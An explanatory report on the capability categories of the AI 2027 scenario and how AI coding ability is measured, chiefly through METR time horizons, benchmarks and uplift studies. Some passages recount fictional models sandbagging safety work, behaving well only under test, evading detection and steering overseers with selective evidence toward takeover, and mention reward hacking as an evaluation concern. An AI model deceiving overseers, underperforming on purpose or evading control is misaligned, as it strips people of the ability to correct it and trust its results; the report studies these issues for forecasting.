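# Six categories of AI capability used in forecasting, and how each is measured

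## What are the six categories, and where do they come from?

The six categories are hacking, coding, politics, biological weapons, robotics and forecasting. They come from the dashboard of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at every mental task. A capability category is a domain of ability in which people track AI progress. Forecasters divide ability into categories because AI systems have uneven skills. The same system can solve a well-specified programming problem very quickly and then fail at a video game it has not seen before. AI companies and governments keep their own lists of categories.

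### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes step by step how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who published a similar forecast in 2021. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, who specialises in forecasting AI chip production and use. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024 in an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, and said that the team wanted a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

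The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower. A year later, the compiler of the *AI 2027 Tracker* judged most of the capability predictions to be running late and the security ones early.

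The main company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional firm that represents whichever real company leads the field. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and each of its models helps build the next. The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI help.

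| Model | When it appears | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Late 2025 | OpenBrain's best public model at that point | Not stated |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025; public release in early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly; hacks well | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly matches the best human experts at designing and running AI experiments | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Outdoes the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | 4, rising to 10 by June |
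| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Outdoes every human at AI research, copy for copy | About 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027, in one ending only | Far exceeds the best human researchers and outmanoeuvres its overseers | Not stated |

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. Researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, a whistleblower has leaked their warning, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four against continuing. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new series, Safer-1 to Safer-4, starting with a model whose reasoning people can read.

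### The dashboard and its scale

On the website, the story runs beside a panel of figures, which Kokotajlo calls a "sliding dashboard that updates the stats as you scroll" in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Six of the figures are bars, one for each category. Others are financial. For October 2027, the panel shows OpenBrain with a value of eight trillion dollars and revenue of 191 billion dollars a year. A separate organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, designed the site, according to *About Us*, a page by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. In the printed edition, a small chart in the margin at the start of each chapter replaces the panel.

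The panel shows forecasts, as Lifland pointed out to AXRP. When a bar grows from one month of the story to the next, the authors expect AI to be more capable by that date, but the change isn't based on a test result. The authors regard their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the effects of AI on AI research start to compound, which makes the trends harder to extend. The bars are presumably less well grounded from then on too.

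The bars compare AI with people. Commenters on the copy of *AI 2027* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, mention two of the levels, amateur and "Human Pro", but nobody seems to have published a definition of either. The printed edition refers readers to the website for an explanation of the numbers. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists five background supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security, but none is about the bars.

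The best remaining evidence of what the levels mean is an argument in the LessWrong comments. One reader objected to the professional rating for coding, saying that coding agents struggled with real codebases and that most working programmers used AI as a sophisticated autocomplete. A reply on the authors' behalf explained that the bar for mid-2025 was at the bottom of the professional range. If the writer of the reply understood the scale correctly, this meant someone who codes for a living but is below average at it. The writer was inclined to accept the objection and considered lowering the starting level into the amateur range.

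The hedge in that reply suggests that somebody speaking for the authors was unsure what their own scale meant, so the levels were probably rough visual guides rather than thresholds with a written test. Another commenter described the same rating as "20% of the way from an amateur to a human pro", which would mean that AI had not yet reached professional level. The bar has labels but no definitions, so either reading is possible.

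The meaning of "professional" is clearer in some categories than in others. Coding has a labour market, so the term is fairly clear there, even if the minimum skill level is not. Politics includes many professions, from lobbyist to head of government, and biological weapons have no open profession to compare with. Readers therefore can't check whether bars of equal height in different categories show equal ability.

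Outside the dashboard, AI 2027 gives more concrete measures of coding and hacking ability, using benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). In a footnote on Agent-1, it predicts a score of 85% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and equates this with the performance of a top professional team on tasks that take such teams four hours. It also predicts a score of 1.3 on RE-Bench, a benchmark for AI research engineering, and equates this with the performance of top experts given eight hours for well-defined tasks. For politics, it relies on verbal comparisons, such as the claim that Agent-5 is better at corporate politics than any group of humans.

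### What each category covers

There seems to be no published explanation for the choice of these six categories. They fit the plot closely, since each is a way an AI system or its owners could gain power. The labels come without definitions, so the scope of each category has to be inferred from the story. The six can be grouped by what they do. Coding speeds up AI research. Hacking, biological weapons and politics could do direct harm, while robotics and forecasting extend an AI's reach or its judgment. This grouping is this report's own, and it is imperfect. For example, Agent-4 uses its hacking skill to run OpenBrain's defences.

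Coding covers writing, testing and repairing software, including the programs that run AI experiments. Progress in coding drives the plot of AI 2027. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing gains once other steps hold up the research. One such step is "research taste", the judgment of which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The story's later milestones (a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and a superintelligent one in November) depend on research taste, but none of the six categories covers it, so the coding bar doesn't show that part of the growth.

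Hacking covers finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. In the story, it makes AI a military matter. By February 2027, Agent-2 is almost as skilled as the top human hackers, and OpenBrain can set thousands of copies looking for weaknesses at the same time, so defenders can't keep up. The US administration moves AI from fifth to second on its list of priorities. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects hacking to frighten people before bioterrorism does, partly because AI is already improving so quickly at coding. In the story, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker.

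The biological weapons category covers help with designing, making or releasing pathogens in order to kill. For most of the story, the worry is that people will misuse AI. Agent-1 could already give terrorists substantial help, and by July 2027 an outside evaluator finds that Agent-3-mini, a cheaper public version of Agent-3, can guide amateurs through designing a weapon. In the race ending, the AI needs no human help. By 2030 Consensus-1, the joint successor to the American and Chinese systems, kills almost everyone by releasing a dozen biological weapons in major cities.

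Politics covers persuasion, lobbying and manoeuvring inside organisations and governments. Agent-5 uses it to get free of its overseers, working out which evidence would alarm the committee and which would reassure it, then making sure that only the reassuring kind appears. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because it gives better advice than any human lobbyist and people in power already want to trust it. They do not depict an AI that can talk anybody into anything. The category also includes mass propaganda, which is a rather different skill. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 could outdo the CIA at influence campaigns if it had a state's resources.

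Robotics covers the design, manufacture and control of machines that act in the physical world. In the story, it frees AI from depending on human labour. The early stages need surprisingly few robots. In 2028 Agent-5 instructs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories, and by the end of that year the factories produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 checks the pace in the slowdown ending against the US car industry, which builds about a million cars a month. It estimates that converting a tenth of the country's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Design is quick in both endings, and the delays come from buying, assembling and moving equipment.

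Forecasting covers judging how likely future events are and how they will unfold. It has the smallest part in the plot, with no chapter or turning point of its own, and mostly supports politics. AI 2027 lists a better sense of how new developments will play out among Agent-5's advantages over human lobbyists. In the slowdown ending, copies of Safer-3 predict the hundred questions leaders are most likely to ask and prepare reports in advance. Its authors are forecasters themselves, which may partly explain why forecasting is one of the six categories.

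### Capability and propensity

All six categories concern capability, which is what a system is able to do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. *AI 2027* makes this distinction in its January 2027 section, where OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The scenario adds that these results show the ability but not whether the model would "want" to use it.

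A researcher can test whether a model is able to break into a server by giving it the task, but to learn whether it would do so unasked, the researcher has to watch it in many situations and guess how it would act in others. OpenBrain's staff write down the goals and rules they want a model to follow and train it on them, but they can't confirm that the training worked. By Agent-4, even watching is unreliable, because the model recognises the tests and behaves well in them.

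How dangerous a capability is depends partly on propensity and partly on who controls the system. When OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse to help terrorists, it is making a claim about propensity, and Agent-1 still has the underlying knowledge. Agent-3-mini is very hard to trick into helping while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers, and OpenBrain had also removed data on biological weapons from Agent-3's training. But when an outside evaluator collects such data from public sources and trains Agent-3-mini further on it, the model gains the dangerous ability. A thief with a copy of the model could do the same. The same score for biological weapons therefore implies much more risk if anybody can retrain the model than if it stays on a guarded server.

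Propensity can also distort the measurement of capability, because a system may score low on a task it could do if it tried. Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on some safety research, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Agent-3 uncovers this by adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finding that their results on some of these tasks improve, when noise should make them worse.

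## How is a capability turned into a number that can be forecast?

The *AI 2027* dashboard has no written test for its bars, so nobody can say for certain whether one of them turned out right. A forecast that people can check needs an operationalisation, which turns a category such as coding into something measurable. This involves naming the ability, choosing tasks to represent it, setting the scoring, choosing the people to compare the AI with, fixing the AI's tools and budget, and writing a rule that settles the forecast. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and their results can differ several-fold.

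The best evidence on this comes from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared AI systems with professionals on 170 tasks. METR has since published enough data for critics to reanalyze the results.

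### From a name to a settled forecast

Even a familiar name like "coding" is ambiguous, since it could mean maintaining software that is already running or writing new programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined real work that the company's researchers give to AI agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the agents needed no human help to complete 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. The gap is much wider between domains. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

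The choice of tasks affects the measured trend even when the capability's name stays the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time of horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite an improvement, but the old one was also a reasonable choice.

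Scoring can be automatic, or it can be holistic, with a person judging the work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues used automatic scoring and turned every result into a pass or a fail. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Automatic scoring is inexpensive and consistent, but it misses flaws the program wasn't written to check for. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises follow-up work in which AI performance dropped substantially under holistic scoring.

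The human baseline is the measured performance of people with a stated level of skill on the same tasks. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as a ten-minute task or a two-hour one. METR mostly uses people without prior knowledge of the project, so its horizons describe what a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in the time. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

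Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a system's best performance. A language model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR's testers first test scaffolds on a small set of tasks and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and the amount of text it processes. A tester who skips the first stage or sets tight limits may record failures that have little to do with the model's ability.

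Whether an AI or a person does better can also depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model was better value than a human at a budget of $1,000, but worse value at $10,000. METR considers the human costs very uncertain because they are based on two interviews and an AI's estimates.

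Finally, the settlement rule has to state a threshold, a deadline, a data source and which systems count. In December 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A forecast of "four hours by the end of 2025" comes true if the rule uses the central estimate, but not if the whole interval must be above four hours. The data source can also be incomplete. By mid-2026, METR's page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a forecast tied to that page could settle late, or on a weaker system.

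Without an agreed rule for measuring a capability, people choose different measures. In comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader judged *AI 2027* by GPT-5's 80% horizon, which was 25 minutes, against a forecast curve that reached four hours by the end of that year. Another used a software benchmark on which the best score was 75%, against a forecast of 85%. Both thought progress was behind the forecast, but the gap looks very large on the first measure and fairly small on the second.

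### How the time horizon works

METR starts with a table of tasks and how long each takes a human, and records whether an AI passed or failed each attempt. The human time is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, or an expert's estimate where no good timing exists. METR then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time.

The curve rests on the odds of success, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Let *h* be the task length at which the AI has even odds, so that the natural logarithm of the odds is zero there. The model assumes that each doubling of task length lowers this logarithm by a fixed amount, *b*, and that each halving raises it by the same amount. For a task of human length *t* and a chance of success *p*, this gives:

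ln(p / (1 − p)) = b (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Solving for *p* produces the formula for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

A computer then finds the values of *h* and *b* that best fit the AI's passes and failures. The value of *h* is the 50% horizon. To get the horizon for any other success rate, solve the same equation for *t*:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 0.6. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so two hours must be halved 2.31 times to reach the 80% horizon. This divides it by almost five, giving about 24 minutes. GPT-5 was close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

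The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *b*. With a steeper slope of 1.2, the 80% horizon in the example would be 54 minutes, and with a slope of 0.3 it would be five minutes. Real slopes are shallow because the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% in a 50% horizon is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. For the average to reach 80%, the tasks have to be short enough that the model consistently fails few of them.

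If the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but reaches each length later. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 and 207 days for the two horizons, which is consistent with this. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The gap between them is about two doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the pace of the time.

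The curve is rigid because it has only two numbers to fit, so better performance can lower a horizon estimate. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered performance was strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched its far end. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement.

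*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty, rather than assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. The estimated curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve accuracy measures. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises, if at all, between tasks that take days and tasks that take months.

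The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calculated that a tenfold error in the horizons would move forecast dates by only about two years, because a factor of ten is little more than three doublings. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

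### Five instruments

The time horizon is one of five common ways to measure a capability.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Which system does better on the same fixed tasks | What ten extra points are worth outside the test |
| Time horizon | Growth over several years on a single scale | Ability in other domains, or on tasks longer than any in the suite |
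| Randomised uplift trial | Whether AI help makes people better at a task | What the AI can do alone, or what a newer model would add |
| Direct contest with people | Whether an AI beats particular opponents under shared rules | How it would do against others, or with a different budget |
| Real-world event | That an AI did something under ordinary conditions | How reliably it could do it again, or what it could do but nobody has tried |

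Benchmark scores are the easiest measure to collect, but they are poor for long-run forecasting. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon master each test, and that scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale, which is the main reason forecasters like the time horizon.

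A horizon doesn't measure how useful an AI is to people. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. A randomised trial measures it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI, so that the keener or more skilled people aren't all in one group. Horizons can't replace such a trial. METR warns that an AI which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more human work to fix. To estimate a speed-up, researchers would also need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output.

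Contest results depend on the rules and the starting point. In the speedrun comparison, the AI models began from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. A model that found no further improvements might have done well two years earlier, when easier gains were available.

Real-world data avoid artificial tasks, but no experimenter controls them. At OpenAI, the estimated success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with METR-style estimates and finds that the METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are less reliable than they appear because Naam projected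 the METR-style figures from a separate index of many benchmarks, but the direction of the difference is believable given METR's own results with holistic scoring.

Critics and defenders of the time horizon mostly agree that test tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges, such as automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to work with, and concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. The two sides disagree about whether the gap between tests and work is stable. If it is, the trend still forecasts real ability, with a delay. Kwa and colleagues' 2025 study found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. Naam argues that the gap has been widening. A computer could still score the messier tasks in the 2025 study, so its results can't show whether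 the gap is stable.

### Why scores drift away from ability

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. Ability can keep rising after that while the score stays the same. For a time horizon, the first sign of saturation is a very wide margin of error, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as passes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

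In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that the suite has plenty of room left if the required success rate is 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about reliability, but very high rates are hard to measure. METR estimates in its January note that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

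Leaked test items usually push scores above real ability, because a model trained on the questions or answers can recall a solution instead of working it out. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. When METR left these tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop was due to chance, since it came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems of a kind the model is generally good at.

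Developers can get a similar effect without a leak by training on tasks that resemble the test. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies train for anyway. Passing one or two more of these tasks would raise a model's horizon noticeably. The model's skill at such tasks is real, but the score exaggerates how well it carries over to other work.

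A system that recognises a test can score too low or too high. It may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if a high score would bring restrictions. It may also look for whatever the scoring program checks and satisfy only that, which makes the score too high. METR searches its runs for this second behaviour, known as reward hacking, and has several people review the suspicious ones before it finalises the scores. Sandbagging is harder to spot because it can look like an ordinary mistake.

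METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are closer to research than writing a program that must reach a pass mark, but their scores depend partly on who judges them, which makes them harder to use in a forecast.

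## How is coding ability measured?

Coding is probably the easiest of the six categories to score automatically, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and time horizons. But in *AI 2027*, coding ability matters mainly because it speeds up AI research, and neither measures that speedup directly. So since 2025, researchers have also tried to measure how much faster people and companies work with AI.

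### SWE-bench and RE-Bench

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. A system receives a project's code and the text of one report, and must change the code to resolve it. A scoring program then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. The changed code must pass the tests that failed before the project's developers resolved the report, without failing any that already passed. The score is the percentage of reports for which the code meets both conditions.

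Some of the reports in the original SWE-bench were too vague to act on, and some of its tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI hired programmers to screen the tasks and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The programmers judged that about nine in ten of these would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The best score passed 80% in November 2025, which leaves little room to tell the leading models apart.

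SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI, uses the same kind of scoring but has longer problems that usually require changes to several files. Some of the problems come from companies' private code, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. When Scale AI released it in September 2025, the best models solved about 23% of the public problems.

A SWE-bench score overstates how much finished work a model can deliver, because code can pass the benchmark's tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, objecting to their quality or to broken project conventions. Maintainers reject some human contributions too, so AI's shortfall is smaller than half.

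RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is closer to the work AI researchers do. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a training script run faster or predicting the best settings for a large model from small experiments. Each comes with a working but mediocre solution and a scoring program, and the system can keep improving the solution until time runs out. Second Thoughts notes that METR designed the tasks so that most human experts could make progress in a full eight hours.

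METR scores RE-Bench solutions on a scale where the starting solution gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. A solution that beats the expert's gets more than 1, and there is no natural maximum. Suppose the starting program is 40% accurate and the expert's is 60% accurate. A system that reaches 66% has gained 26 percentage points, while the expert gained 20, so it scores 1.3, the level AI 2027 predicted for Agent-1.

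Whether AI agents or human experts score higher depends on the time limit. In METR's original comparison, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents progressed quickly at first and then stalled, while the humans kept finding improvements.

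### Coding horizons in 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises, estimated that the best public models of February and March had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours.

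The ranges are wide because METR's suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Results on a few tasks therefore determine whether the estimate is closer to a day's work or a week's.

Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then really be 5 or 28 hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers also rejected as invalid at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed.

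### Why coding comes first in AI 2027

OpenBrain focuses on speeding up AI research because it is racing its American rivals and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story. Coding has the most direct effect on the other categories on the dashboard, because AI research consists largely of writing and running software. A model that codes well can help build its successor, which is likely to be better at hacking, politics and everything else.

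The key milestone is the superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. Agent-3 reaches it in March 2027. The milestone covers building experiments but not choosing them, which requires research taste. A system can be much better at one than the other. In January 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at building experiments, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists.

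The scenario measures AI's effect on research with the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI produces as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it, so a project that would have taken six months takes four.

The multiplier applies to the whole research process, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. A tool that halves the time researchers spend writing code will therefore raise it to well below two. It also leaves out growth in computing power, which *AI 2027* considers responsible for about half of AI progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of *m* changes the overall speed of AI progress to:

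overall speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × m

A multiplier of 1.5 makes overall AI progress 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 4 makes it 2.5 times as fast.

With a high multiplier, research reaches its limits sooner, but the limits remain. In the scenario's example, a training cost halves every year with ordinary research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in total, because researchers would run out of savings within weeks.

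### Why automating all coding gives only a fourfold multiplier

Agent-3's copies code at thirty times human speed, yet OpenBrain's research goes only four times as fast. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how this can happen. Let *c* be the share of research time that goes into coding, and let *s* be how many times faster coding becomes. If everything else takes as long as before, then:

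research speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

| Share of research time spent coding | Speed-up if coding is 30 times faster | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |

Once coding is thirty times faster, making it faster still has little effect, because nearly all the remaining time goes into other work. If coding takes up three-quarters of research time and then becomes instant, the formula gives a fourfold speed-up. This is an illustration, not the scenario's own calculation. Real research is more flexible than the formula assumes. If coding took almost no time, researchers could test ideas that weren't worth the effort before, or write more efficient experiments that finish sooner. But they would still need computing power to run the experiments and judgment to choose them.

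### Does AI make developers faster?

The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be careful with all later self-reported figures.

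The result no longer describes current tools. In a February update on a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task times by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first study (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out of an experiment that requires half of the work to be done without it.

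A newer design avoids this problem by giving everybody AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI should be larger, since both groups had AI. However, the pilot covered only one task, and it was scored automatically, which is the kind of work AI does best.

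Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate how much a team gains from AI, because people often use it for extra jobs that it does quickly but that were hardly worth doing. If a developer spends a day using AI to build ten minor tools that would have taken two weeks by hand, the speed-up on those tasks is about tenfold, but the team may gain very little. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team.

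Estimates for AI companies are mostly indirect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. In July, Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The models implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the argument depends on AI-written code being as good and as concise as older human code. If the new code is three times as wordy, much of the eightfold increase disappears.

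OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up 30% of their computing power. The trades are hypothetical, but the questions make researchers weigh agents against other things they need, which an ordinary productivity question doesn't.

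OpenAI also counts 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

### The November 2026 findings on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest outside look so far at whether AI is speeding up a leading company. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

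The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but this estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was and could explain the lower figure.

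METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff who used the strongest internal model made far more dramatic claims, rating themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from quick Slack polls and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

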